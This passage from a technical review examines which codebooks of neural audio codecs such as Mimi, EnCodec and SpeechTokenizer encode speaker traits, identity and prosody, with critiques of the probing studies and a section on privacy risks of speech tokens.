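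Borsos and colleagues concluded that semantic tokens carry little information about the speaker. But AudioLM, like the language model in Volhejn's test of Mimi, could generate speech in another voice, so the tokens may hold more information about the speaker than it used. The 3.2% score is also about nine times what guessing would give. If the tokens had revealed only the speaker's sex, the score would have been about 0.7%. They also carried some other clue to the speaker's identity, perhaps the speaking rate or the text itself, since LibriSpeech's speakers mostly read different passages.

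Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, tested whether semantic tokens can identify the speaker. They clustered HuBERT's outputs, counted how often each cluster occurred in a recording, and trained a classifier on those counts alone. With 20 Mandarin speakers, guessing would be 5% accurate. The classifier reached 38% with 50 clusters from HuBERT's ninth layer and 89% with 1,000 clusters. These semantic tokens therefore carry information about the voice, and a larger set of tokens carries more of it.

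### Seven traits in 17 codecs

The broadest study of where codecs keep traits of the voice other than identity is *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They tested 17 codecs for information about sex, age group, accent, emotion, voice quality (such as husky or nasal), speech flow (fluent speech or various kinds of stutter and hesitation) and non-verbal sounds (such as laughter and coughs). The codecs have 4 to 32 codebooks each and include EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer, PAST and the 32-codebook version of Mimi, but not SNAC.

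The method is partial decoding, with pretrained classifiers in place of human listeners:

1. Encode a recording, then rebuild it from codebook 0 alone, from codebooks 0 and 1, and so on.
2. Run a classifier for the trait on the original and on each rebuilt version.
3. Measure how well the classifier's decisions on the rebuilt versions agree with its decisions on the originals.
4. Find how many codebooks it takes for the agreement to come close to its value with the full set.

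The comparison is with the classifier's own decision on the original, even when that decision is wrong. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

```
kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)
```

Here p_o is the share of recordings on which the two decisions agree, and p_e is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the classifier chooses each class. Suppose the decisions agree on 90% of recordings. If the classifier chooses "female" and "male" equally often, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If it chooses "fluent" 90% of the time and "stutter" 10% of the time, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is only 0.44.

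They also reweighted the recordings so that every trait had the same mix of right and wrong classifier decisions and of common and rare classes. Otherwise, a trait might seem harder to preserve only because its classifier was less accurate.

Trait depth is then the relative position of the codebook at which kappa first reaches 90% of its final value:

```
d = (k - 1) / (K - 1)   for the smallest k with kappa(k) ≥ 0.9 × kappa(K)
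```

K is the number of codebooks in the codec and k is the number used in decoding. Suppose a codec has 8 codebooks and its kappa for accent is 0.80 with all of them, so the threshold is 0.72. If kappa is 0.50 with one codebook, 0.68 with two and 0.74 with three, adding the third codebook (codebook 2) brings kappa above the threshold, and the trait depth is 2/7, or 0.29. A depth of 0 means codebook 0 is enough, and a depth of 1 means all the codebooks are needed.

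Averaged over the codecs, sex took the fewest codebooks to recover, followed by speech flow. Emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds came in the middle, and voice quality and age group took the most. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which the first codebooks hold information about the speaker and the later ones add fine acoustic detail, because age and a husky voice are also traits of the speaker but take many more codebooks to recover than sex does.

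Lee and colleagues suggest that the order may depend on how long a stretch of speech each cue occupies, but say this needs testing. They also point out that classifying sex is an easy choice between two categories, for which pitch or the overall shape of the spectrum may be enough. The accent classifier distinguishes 16 labels, so a small distortion could more easily change its output. The order may therefore partly reflect how fine a distinction each classifier makes.

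### Laughter, sneezes and accents

Categories within a trait can differ as much as the traits do. Laughter reached the threshold at about 20% depth, while sneezing and coughing needed 50 to 60%. Laughter usually involves some voicing, as vowels do, whereas a sneeze is a brief burst of noise. The types of speech flow differed much less, all reaching the threshold at roughly 30 to 40%.

The more widely represented accents of English had shallower depths than Irish and South African English. Common emotions such as anger and sadness also had shallower depths than fear, surprise and disgust. Lee and colleagues suspect that both patterns come from the codecs' training data, which probably contain more of the common categories. If so, a codec with few codebooks would preserve some people's accents less well than others'.

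Their results for age don't support that explanation. Adults between 30 and 60 probably supply most of the training speech, yet this group had a slightly greater depth than the others. The rarer categories may also be harder for the classifiers, since the reweighting balances the traits but not the individual accents or emotions. The emotion test used only 600 clips from 10 speakers, so it can't have included many examples of disgust.

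### Why distillation raises the score at codebook 0 and also the trait depth

With codebook 0 alone, distilled codecs preserved more information about most traits than codecs without a teacher. Surprisingly, their trait depths were also greater.

The two results are compatible because depth is measured relative to each codec's own final score. Suppose that kappa in a distilled codec rises from 0.5 with codebook 0 to 0.9 with the full set, while in a plain codec it rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With codebook 0 alone, the distilled codec already matches the plain codec's final score. But to reach 90% of its own final score, the distilled codec needs a kappa of 0.81, while the plain codec needs only 0.45, so the distilled codec may well need more codebooks. Lee and colleagues conclude that distillation helps codebook 0 but that the later codebooks still add a good deal.

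The difference could also come from the number of codebooks. Six of the nine distilled codecs have eight codebooks, while four of the eight plain codecs have 32. A codec that reaches its threshold with five codebooks has a depth of 4/7 = 0.57 if it has eight, and 4/31 = 0.13 if it has 32. The plain codecs would therefore look shallower even if both groups needed the same number of codebooks to reach the threshold. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the groups and advise caution.

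The same problem may explain a contradiction in their results on frame rate. In two pairs of codecs with the same basic design, the version with the higher frame rate kept more information in its early codebooks. This held for all seven traits in FunCodec (50 Hz against 25 Hz) and for most in DualCodec (25 Hz against 12.5 Hz). Across all 17 codecs, however, traits were deeper in those at 50 Hz or above than in the slower ones. Four of the seven slower codecs have at least 25 codebooks, compared with two of the ten faster ones, which again makes the slower group look shallow.

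The paired comparisons are more trustworthy, though the bitrate also differs within each pair. Each FunCodec codebook uses 500 bits per second at 50 Hz and 250 at 25 Hz, so the early codebooks of the 50 Hz version can hold twice as much information per second. The DualCodec versions also differ in their number of codebooks.

PAST comes in an ordinary version and a streaming version that can run live, and their results differed little. With all codebooks in use, the ordinary version had higher agreement for six of the seven traits. It reached its threshold earlier for accent, voice quality and age group, and later for emotion. The two versions tied on the other three traits.

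Moshi uses only the first eight of Mimi's 32 codebooks, which end at a relative depth of 7/31 = 0.23. If Mimi resembled the average codec, laughter would reach its threshold within those eight codebooks, but coughs would not. Moshi's tokens could still carry a fair amount of information about coughs, because the threshold is 90% of what all 32 codebooks achieve.

### Low ceilings and degraded audio

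A codec can have a shallow depth because it preserves accents poorly. If it garbles them even with every codebook in use, its final kappa is low, and it may reach 90% of that value with the first codebook. Readers need the absolute kappa values to distinguish such a codec from one that preserves accents well from the start. Lee and colleagues provide these values on an interactive web page.

Audio rebuilt from one or two codebooks also sounds unnatural, and a classifier trained on ordinary recordings may give a different output because of the distortion. Lee and colleagues checked five of the traits with other classifiers, and the agreement scores correlated well across classifiers (0.87 to 0.98 over all codebook depths). With codebook 0 alone, which gives the worst audio, some correlations fell below 0.8. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one classifier's peculiarities, but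 distortion could bias several classifiers in the same way.

Human listeners might judge the rebuilt voices quite differently from a classifier. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a classifier given only the frequencies between 16 and 20 kHz identified the speaker in 43% of recordings from a set of 98 speakers, where guessing would score about 1%. They then asked 45 people to rate how alike two voices sounded, from 1 to 5. Two recordings of the same person, filtered to leave only 12 to 20 kHz, scored 1.07, while unfiltered recordings of two different people scored 2.29. Such narrow bands of sound are unnatural, which probably lowered the ratings, but a classifier can evidently use differences that people don't hear as a difference in voice.

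### From sex to identity

Lee and colleagues found information about the speaker's sex in the early codebooks, but they did not test identity. Their result doesn't show that these codebooks identify the speaker, because knowing the speaker's sex removes at most one bit of uncertainty, whereas picking one person out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

In several experiments, SpeechTokenizer encoded the speaker's identity mostly after codebook 0. Sadok and colleagues took 720 recordings of 24 LibriSpeech speakers, averaged each recording's codewords over time and plotted the averages with t-SNE. Recordings of the same speaker barely grouped together in codebook 0, but formed clear clusters in codebook 3 and looser ones in codebook 7. The estimated mutual information between tokens and speaker also peaked at codebook 3. In the voice-swapping test by SpeechTokenizer's designers, the output likewise had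 most of the second speaker's voice by codebook 3.

Averaging over time suits this question because it blurs individual speech sounds and keeps what is constant in the recording. That can include the microphone and room as well as the voice, which is a problem if each speaker recorded at home with their own equipment, as LibriSpeech's volunteers generally did.

Mousavi, Duret and colleagues (2024), in *DASB*, trained speaker recognition networks directly on tokens of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. One task was to name the speaker, and the other was verification, or deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The usual measure for verification is the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept strangers and wrongly reject the right person at the same rate. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

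| Input | Speaker identified | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM, continuous outputs | 99.7% | 2.1% |
| WavLM clusters, 2 layers | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| WavLM clusters, 6 layers | 92.3% | 13.5% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 2 codebooks | 73.2% | 24.2% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 8 codebooks | 96.8% | 10.5% |
| EnCodec, 2 codebooks | 89.8% | 18.3% |
| EnCodec, 8 codebooks | 94.3% | 13.5% |
| Mimi, 8 codebooks | 79.5% | 18.7% |
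| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 63.9% | 23.9% |

Sadok and colleagues' plots suggest that SpeechTokenizer's later codebooks add a lot of information about the speaker. But the first two, codebooks 0 and 1, are enough to pick the right person out of more than a thousand nearly three times in four. Mousavi and colleagues did not test codebook 0 by itself, so codebook 1 may account for most of that accuracy.

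Mimi's scores got worse with 32 codebooks. Repeated runs also varied widely, by about 14 percentage points for identification, so the network probably had difficulty learning from so many tokens at once. The scores are therefore a lower limit on what the tokens contain.

Liang, Li and Lee (2026), in *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, show how far below the true level such scores can be. They trained a network on EnCodec tokens to imitate the outputs of a second network that had learned to recognize speakers from spectrograms. The table compares its equal error rates on VoxCeleb1 with those of an earlier system that learned from speaker labels alone. Each EnCodec codebook uses 750 bits per second, so the bitrates they report correspond to these numbers of codebooks:

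| EnCodec codebooks | Earlier system | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 16 | – | 1.2% |
| 32 | – | 1.1% |

The new training halved the error with two codebooks, even though the earlier system was trained on more data. The spectrogram network had an error rate of 0.9%, so the full set of EnCodec tokens loses very little of the speaker's identity. Most of the improvement comes from the first eight codebooks, and codebooks 2 and 3 alone cut the error by two thirds.

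Zhou and colleagues tested EnCodec's codebooks one at a time, again using only token counts from 20 speakers. Speaker identification accuracy was 53.5% with codebook 0, 65.0% with codebook 1 and 67.2% with codebook 2, then fell to 47.0% with codebook 3 and about 36% with codebooks 6 and 7. All eight together gave 67.0%, no better than codebook 2 alone. This may be because the codebooks repeat much of the same information, but token counts also ignore the order of the tokens and how they combine within a frame, which matters a great deal in a residual chain.

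EnCodec has no teacher, so nothing in its training discourages codebook 0 from encoding the speaker's identity, but codebooks 1 and 2 did better than codebook 0. One possible reason is that codebook 0 uses its 1,024 entries for the largest differences in the signal, such as loud versus quiet or vowel versus hiss, and that differences between voices are smaller.

Decoded speech also keeps the speaker's identity at moderate bitrates. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) reports equal error rates of 2.0 to 3.2% for speech rebuilt from four EnCodec codebooks. Several low-bitrate and semantic tokenizers, including FocalCodec and one version of WavTokenizer, lost the speaker's identity.

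### Tokens that only men or only women produce

Ballier and colleagues counted how many tokens in each of Mimi's codebooks occurred with speakers of only one gender in TIMIT. In codebook 1, 265 of the 858 tokens in use (30.9%) did. The share was 22.1% in codebook 2 and between 5.7% and 9.5% in the other six, including codebook 0.

Some of these tokens must be exclusive to one gender by chance, and TIMIT makes this more likely because roughly 70% of its speakers are men. Suppose a token has nothing to do with gender and occurs five times, each time with a different speaker. The chance that all five are men or all five are women is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 17%. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be 6%. For a token that occurs ten times, the chance falls to 3% in TIMIT and 0.2% in a balanced corpus, so the imbalance matters mainly for rare tokens.

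It can't easily explain why codebook 1 stands out, though, because all eight codebooks encoded the same recordings. Codebook 1 also used the fewest distinct tokens, so each occurred more often on average and was less likely to be exclusive by chance. Many of its tokens could still be rare, and in the 30.9% figure a token that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a hundred times.

A token that only one person produces also counts as gender-exclusive, so the figure reflects speaker identity as well as gender. Shuffling the gender labels among the speakers and counting again would show how many exclusive tokens to expect by chance. The share of all frames that have an exclusive token would show how often a listener could tell the speaker's gender from codebook 1 alone.

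If codebook 1 really does concentrate information about the speaker's sex, that would make sense given Mimi's design. Codebook 1 approximates the whole latent, so it should capture large differences between voices, and men and women differ on average in both pitch and vocal tract length. Such a concentration would also agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that sex is the shallowest trait.

### Privacy

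Replacing recordings with codec tokens does not make the speaker anonymous. With a public codec such as EnCodec or Mimi, anyone who has the full set of tokens can decode them and hear the speaker's voice.

Keeping only the semantic tokens removes part of the voice but can leave enough to identify the speaker. In Onda and colleagues' experiment, the speaker could still be identified from tokens trained only for transcription in a fifth of VoxCeleb1 recordings. An attacker with a better method might succeed more often, as Liang and colleagues did with EnCodec's tokens, so a failed attack is weak evidence that tokens are safe to share.

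Research on speaker de-identification, which alters a recording to hide who is speaking, gives similar reasons for caution, although it is not about codec tokens. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov et al., 2025) found that every system tested leaked some information about identity. With the worst system, the true speaker was among the attacker's top 50 candidates 45% of the time.

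Traits can also identify people without a match to a known voice. Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, showed that ready-made classifiers could recover traits such as sex, age range and dialect from de-identified speech, without access to the original recordings. Lee and colleagues' labels for sex, age and accent allow 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 combinations, and in a workplace of a few hundred people some would fit only one person.

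Lee and colleagues suggest that knowing the codebook depth at which each trait is encoded could help developers choose which codebooks to regenerate when they anonymize speech. It could also help someone manipulate a speaker's traits, so they released no editing tools. Developers who anonymize speech this way would need to test for more than identity. In *Beyond EER* (2026), Seo, Aulov and colleagues compared five de-identification systems and found that a single measure, such as the equal error rate, can misrepresent how much privacy a system provides.

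## Where is prosody encoded, and how well?

Prosody, meaning the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, belongs partly to the message and partly to the speaker's voice, so it fits neither the "semantic" nor the "acoustic" label. Raising the pitch at the end of "They honored Melanie" turns it into a question, but pitch also depends on the speaker, since some people speak at a higher pitch than others or vary their pitch more.

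Suppose a man's pitch rises from 100 to 150 Hz and a woman's from 200 to 300 Hz. Both rise by a factor of 1.5, so on a logarithmic scale the two contours have the same shape at different heights. *SDP-Codec* (2026) uses this to split pitch in two:

```
normalized pitch = (log pitch - mean) / standard deviation
```

The codec encodes the normalized pitch contour together with the content, and a separate speaker representation holds the mean and spread of the pitch. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer don't separate pitch this way, so it can end up in any of their codebooks.

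Designers have disagreed about which tokens encode prosody. SpeechTokenizer expected the later codebooks to hold it, along with the timbre of the voice. AudioLM suggested in 2022 that semantic tokens capture most of it, because speech generated several times from the same semantic tokens varied a lot in voice and room acoustics but only slightly in rhythm and intonation. This was an impression from listening, and the generated versions were compared only with each other. A model trained on audiobooks may read a given sentence in much the same way every time, whatever the original speaker did.

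### English tunes in Mimi

The most detailed study of intonation in Mimi is *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (March 2026), by Vigneaux and Cole. A nuclear tune is the pitch pattern from the last accented word to the end of the phrase. In a standard theory of American English intonation, it consists of three tones, each high (H) or low (L), which gives eight basic tunes. HHH starts high and rises higher, LLL stays low, and HLL rises then falls. The first tone, the pitch accent, helps show which information is new or in focus. The other two help distinguish questions from statements.

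The recordings come from an experiment that Cole, Steffman and colleagues reported in *Hierarchical distinctions in the production and perception of nuclear tunes* (2023). Thirty Americans heard a tune on three synthesized sentences and then said a new sentence, such as "They honored Melanie", with the same tune. Vigneaux and Cole used 4,608 of these imitations and 48 of the synthesized sentences, or 4,656 recordings in total.

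The speakers did not keep all eight tunes apart. When Cole and colleagues clustered the pitch contours of the imitations, they found five groups: LLL, LHH, LLH with LHL, HLL with HLH, and HHH with HHL. Vigneaux and Cole therefore trained probes on the five clusters as well as on the eight tunes. Each probe worked as follows:

1. Encode the recording with Mimi and keep the vectors for the final word.
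2. Combine them into one vector by taking a weighted average over time.
3. Reduce that vector to its main directions of variation.
4. Train a linear classifier to name the tune.

They did this for Mimi's unquantized latents and then for the codewords of each codebook separately. The latents always did at least as well as any codebook, with these results:

| Task | Always choosing the most common class | Linear probe on the latents |
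|---|---|---|
| Eight tunes | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Five clusters | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Rising or falling tune | 0.50 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

Scores were highest for telling HHH from LLL, the two most different tunes. Tunes that differed only in the pitch accent were harder to tell apart than tunes that differed in the last two tones.

Codebook 1 did better than codebook 0 on every task, and codebooks 0 to 2 all beat the baseline by at least a third. Vigneaux and Cole argue that a truly "semantic" codebook should be the main one to encode tunes, since tunes carry meaning and do not depend on the speaker. They note that WavLM, codebook 0's teacher, was developed with a benchmark on which prosody matters for only one task, emotion recognition. They chose the probes' settings using the latents and reused those settings for the codebooks, which could make the codebooks look somewhat worse than they are but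 shouldn't favor codebook 1 over codebook 0 in any obvious way.

A nonlinear probe on the latents hardly improved accuracy on the binary contrasts but raised it by 24% on the five clusters, to about 0.56. The latents therefore contain more information about the tunes than a linear probe can extract.

### Familiar speakers and averaged frames

Vigneaux and Cole put 70% of the recordings in the training set and 15% in the test set, with the same mix of tunes in each. They don't mention keeping the speakers in the test set out of the training set. In the original experiment, each speaker said each sentence with each tune six times. If the split was random, a test recording had a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of having at least one of its five near-duplicates in the training set. Accuracy for new speakers could well be lower than the reported accuracy.

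The probe's design has the opposite effect, because averaging over time discards the order of the frames. Suppose each frame recorded only the pitch at that moment. A rise through 100, 150 and 200 Hz and a fall through 200, 150 and 100 Hz would both average 150. The weights partly solve this:

```
w_i is proportional to exp( -δ_F × i - δ_B × (N - i) )
```

Here i is the frame's position, from 0 to N, and the two decay rates δ are set for each task. A large δ_B puts most of the weight on the end of the word. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the rise averages 180 Hz and the fall 120 Hz, so the probe can distinguish them. But one average still can't give the start, middle and end of a contour separately, and the eight tunes differ in all three. Mimi's latents can also reflect earlier audio, so a late frame might encode that the pitch has been rising. The probe would then depend on Mimi having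 already encoded the rise.

Vigneaux and Cole conclude that accuracy on the five clusters is far from human performance, and say this suggests a fundamental limitation of current codecs. But the listeners in these experiments never sorted tunes into five classes; an algorithm produced the five clusters from pitch contours. In *Shape matters* (Cole, Tilsen and Steffman, 2022), listeners heard two synthesized tunes and said whether they were the same. When the tunes differed, listeners were right 80% of the time on average, but they did no better than chance on four of the pairs.

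A fairer comparison is with a neural network that Cole and colleagues trained on pitch contours alone. It identified the eight tunes with 65% accuracy, about twice the 31% of the probe on Mimi's latents. Both were tested on random splits, so both had the advantage of familiar speakers. However, the network processed each contour in order, and Cole and colleagues had removed the 11% of recordings with pitch-tracking errors. The Mimi study used 4,608 imitations, more than the 4,320 that 30 speakers with 144 recordings each could supply, so it probably included recordings that the earlier analysis left out. The gap between 65% and 31% therefore reflects information lost in Mimi's encoding, information lost by averaging its frames, and a difference in the data. Running the same kind of network on Mimi's frames in order would show how much of the gap is due to the codec.

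### One sentence with 1,029 versions of its last syllable

Ballier and colleagues tested prosody in Mimi with much more tightly controlled speech. They resynthesized the sentence "He arrived on time", changing only the last syllable. They varied its pitch from 100 to 490 Hz in 10 Hz steps, its duration from 10 to 390 ms in 10 ms steps, and its glissando (how the pitch glides within the syllable).

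A nearest-neighbour classifier compared the 1,029 versions using the tokens for eight frames around the changed syllable, which gave 64 tokens per version across the eight codebooks. For each version, it found the five others that shared the most tokens with it, giving more weight to the more informative positions, and predicted the most common value among those five.

| Property | Exactly right |
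|---|---|
| Duration | 92.3% |
| Pitch | 15.5% |
| Glissando | 8.1% |

With 40 pitch values, guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time, so 15.5% accuracy is well above chance. Ballier and colleagues say that accuracy for glissando is also well above chance, but they don't give the number of glissando values.

They also warn that the duration result may be mechanical, since a longer syllable takes up more 80 ms frames. The frame count would give the duration only to the nearest 80 ms, though, and the classifier had to pick the right 10 ms step. The finer detail could come from the frame where the syllable ends, which contains slightly more speech and less silence when the syllable is 10 ms longer. The last two tokens in each codebook were the most predictive, which fits this explanation. The classifier may just have recognized where the sound stopped, which would be much harder in running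 speech, where another word usually follows.

Codebook 0 produced only 27 distinct tokens, compared with 823 in codebook 7, so it evidently stayed fairly stable while the prosody changed. But the variety in codebook 7 doesn't show that it encodes prosody, because the last codebook in a residual chain represents a small leftover error that almost any change in the audio would alter. Codebooks 1 to 3 were the most informative about duration and glissando, and codebooks 0 to 3 were the most informative about pitch.

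Ballier and colleagues also compared the tokens with the three properties using canonical correlation analysis. The strongest correlation was 0.498, or about 25% of the variance. They report no significance test, and because the method combines so many tokens, it could find some correlation by chance.

### Why pitch looks strong in one study and weak in the other

Mimi seems to represent pitch well judging by the 0.89 accuracy for HHH against LLL, but badly judging by the 15.5% from Ballier and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Telling a high rise from a low fall requires only a rough idea of the pitch, whereas Ballier and colleagues required the exact value out of 40, so predicting 210 Hz when the answer was 200 Hz was as wrong as predicting 490 Hz. Their task also required more precision at high pitches, because a 10 Hz step is 1.7 semitones at the bottom of their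 range but only 0.4 at the top.

Their classifier also ignored the distances between codewords. In codebook 1, the codewords for 200 Hz and 210 Hz could be close neighbours but have the token numbers 17 and 1,804. A classifier given only these numbers treats the two tokens as no more alike than either is to the token for 490 Hz. Vigneaux and Cole gave their probes the codewords themselves, so similar codewords led to similar predictions.

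The set of versions may have made pitch even harder to identify. Suppose each combination of pitch and duration occurred only once, and the classifier is given a version with a pitch of 200 Hz and a duration of 150 ms. Changing the duration shifts the sound relative to the frames, which could alter many tokens at once. The versions that share the most tokens with this one would then be the others that last 150 ms, all of which would have the wrong pitch. This would raise the duration score and lower the pitch score, even if the tokens represented pitch quite well. Ballier and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three changes, so the size of the effect is unclear.

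A better test with the same recordings would predict pitch from the codewords and report the average error in semitones, using durations held out from training. So far, the two studies support the claim that Mimi's tokens distinguish broad pitch movements and that these are not encoded mainly in codebook 0. They do not show how finely the tokens represent pitch.

### Pitch in other codecs

Sadok and colleagues looked for pitch in SpeechTokenizer and BigCodec, using LibriSpeech's clean test set. To reduce the effect of different speech sounds, they kept only the codec tokens that coincided with one particular HuBERT token, which corresponds to a vowel. They labelled each codec token with the average pitch of the frames where the two coincided and plotted the codewords with t-SNE. Tokens with similar pitch barely grouped together, apart from a small cluster of high-pitched tokens in SpeechTokenizer's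 codebook 1. Pitch also varied by about 40 Hz (one standard deviation) among frames with the same token, so a single token predicts pitch poorly.

SpeechTokenizer's tokens had much lower estimated mutual information with pitch than with the speaker or the speech sounds, so Sadok and colleagues suggest that pitch is probably the hardest of the three to decode from codec tokens. The estimate for pitch was highest in codebook 1.

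In their next experiment, they trained a Transformer to predict pitch from whole token sequences and tested it on PTDB, a corpus with reference pitch values. The average error, presumably in Hz, was 6.5 for SpeechTokenizer and 7.0 for BigCodec, compared with 4.6 for the same kind of network given a spectrogram. The tokens had therefore kept most of the pitch information, but in combinations that a plot of single codewords doesn't reveal.

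SpeechTokenizer's codebook 0 preserves pitch less well on its own. In their experiments on the Phonological Tokenizer, Onda and colleagues converted TIMIT recordings to another voice using only this codebook. The pitch of the result had a correlation of 0.383 with the original pitch, about the same as for WavLM clusters (0.371). Distillation therefore seems to make codebook 0 about as weak at encoding pitch as clustered tokens are.

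This weakness isn't inherent in tokens from a single codebook. *Kanade* includes a probe that predicts the pitch contour, normalized for each recording, from the tokens. At 25 tokens per second, the correlation between the predicted and true contours was 0.75 for Kanade's tokens and 0.53 for k-means clusters. The probe was a two-layer Transformer, so it could use the surrounding tokens as well as the current one.

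### What tone languages reveal about quantization

In a tone language, pitch distinguishes words, so researchers can test whether tokens preserve pitch without deciding what an intonation means. Mandarin has four main tones (high, rising, falling-rising and falling), as Osakuade and King explain in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024). Yorùbá, a West African language, mainly uses level tones.

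Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, measured how much tone information remains when continuous speech representations become tokens. For each language, they quantized the outputs of a HuBERT-type encoder in several ways and trained probes to identify the vowel and its tone from the codewords rather than the token numbers. The scores are F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

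| Representation | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous outputs | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| k-means, 500 clusters | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| k-means on each vowel's average | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| RVQ, 4 codebooks of 125 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| k-means in two stages, 50 + 450 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Ordinary clustering left the vowels almost intact but lost much of the tone. Osakuade and King attribute this to speech sounds accounting for much more of the variation in the encoder's outputs than tones do. In a toy example, four vowels lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 on a line, and a high or low tone moves each one up or down by 1. With four clusters, k-means does best by centering one on each vowel, so the cluster labels don't record the tone. Subtracting the cluster's center from each point leaves +1 or −1,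 and a second codebook with two entries recovers the tone completely.

The first stage of the two-stage method in the last row has 50 clusters, about as many as there are phonemes, and the second stage clusters what remains. This could also explain why SpeechTokenizer's codebook 1 has the most information about pitch, since codebook 0 has already removed many of the differences between speech sounds. It doesn't explain the result for Mimi, because Mimi's codebook 1 receives the full latent. That codebook may do better because it has no teacher pulling it towards speech sounds.

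The discrete methods in the table all have 500 codewords in total, but they use different numbers of bits. One codebook of 500 entries gives 9 bits per frame, four codebooks of 125 give 28, and the two-stage method gives about 14. Part of the improvement in tone may therefore come from the higher bitrate. Enlarging a single codebook also helps. With 5,000 clusters (12.3 bits), k-means scored 0.87 for Mandarin tone, higher than the four-codebook quantizer. Osakuade and King reject this solution because a language model would have to handle a much larger vocabulary.

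Averaging each vowel's frames before clustering lowered the score for Mandarin tone from 0.70 to 0.57 but barely changed the score for Yorùbá. Averaging preserves a level tone but removes most of a contour such as a rise or a fall. English tunes are also contours, which is another reason to suspect that the averaging in Vigneaux and Cole's probes hid some of what Mimi encodes.

These experiments used clustered encoder outputs and did not include codecs. The Yorùbá data also came from a single speaker, so the experiments did not test whether the probe could distinguish a high tone from a high-pitched voice.

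### Changing the prosody and counting the tokens that change

Probes and voice conversion both involve a trained component that can affect the result. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, avoid this by changing the prosody of a recording and counting how many tokens change. They split TIMIT recordings into pitch, spectral envelope and noisiness, raised the pitch of one word by 15%, and put the speech back together. They then compared its tokens with those of a version that had gone through the same process without the change:

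```
token error rate = (tokens replaced + inserted + deleted) / tokens in the original
```

If a word's original tokens are 17, 17, 52, 301, 301 and its new ones are 17, 52, 52, 301, 301, one of the five has changed, a rate of 20%. For clusters from HuBERT's tenth layer, raising the pitch changed 5.9% of the word's tokens with 100 clusters and 9.4% with 2,000. Clustering emotional speech instead of audiobooks raised the 9.4% to 11.0%.

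Onda and colleagues also raised the pitch of the whole recording by the same 15% and again counted only the tokens of the target word. Fewer of them changed, even though the word had changed in the same way. The tokens therefore reflect a word's pitch relative to the words around it, which matters for emphasis. The difference was greater for loudness, where turning up the whole recording left the tokens almost unchanged. Data2vec and ContentVec, two other speech encoders, behaved like HuBERT, while emotion2vec, which learns a summary of each recording's emotion, responded more to changes in the whole recording.

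*Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to codecs. The researchers changed the volume of 1,000 recordings by 5 or 10 decibels, shifted the pitch by 1 or 3 semitones, or added very faint noise. CosyVoice 2's tokenizer, trained on speech recognition, changed the fewest tokens in every case, especially when only the volume changed. Three tokenizers trained to reconstruct speech changed more, and one of them, TaDiCodec, replaced nearly all its tokens after the stronger changes.

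Because An and colleagues tested only one tokenizer trained for recognition, they treat it as a hypothesis that such training weakens prosody in the tokens. Their measure also captures sensitivity unrelated to prosody, since reconstruction tokenizers changed more tokens for noise as well as for pitch. A more informative measure would be how much more the tokens change for a pitch shift than for barely noticeable noise. The volume changes also appear to have applied to whole recordings. If so, CosyVoice 2's low sensitivity might resemble that of HuBERT, whose tokens still changed when a single word got louder.

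A changed token also doesn't show that the new pitch can be recovered from it, a limitation Onda and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. A tiny change of any kind can move a latent near the border between two codewords from one to the other.

In their main experiment, An and colleagues tested whether a language model can control prosody through CosyVoice 2's tokens. They fine-tuned the model on 5,858 hours of Mandarin, with markers in the text for characters that were long, short, high or low. Afterwards, a marker for lengthening increased a character's average duration from 240 to 391 ms. A marker for rising pitch increased the rise only from 6 to 11 Hz, although characters had to be at least 100 Hz above the phrase's average to get that marker in training. The weak effect on pitch could come from the tokens, the fine-tuning or the decoder. Duration is easier to control because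 the model can produce more tokens, here about four more at 40 ms each.

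## What happens to the speech when tokens are changed?

Onda and colleagues altered the pitch of recordings and counted how many tokens changed. The reverse experiment is to alter the tokens, decode them and examine the resulting speech. Altering the tokens from codebook 0 shows whether the decoder's output depends on them. A probe can't show this, because it may detect vowels in codebook 0 even if the decoder produces vowels using only the other codebooks.

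Researchers have tried deleting codebooks, overwriting tokens with constant or arbitrary values, and exchanging codebooks between two recordings.

### Deleting codebooks

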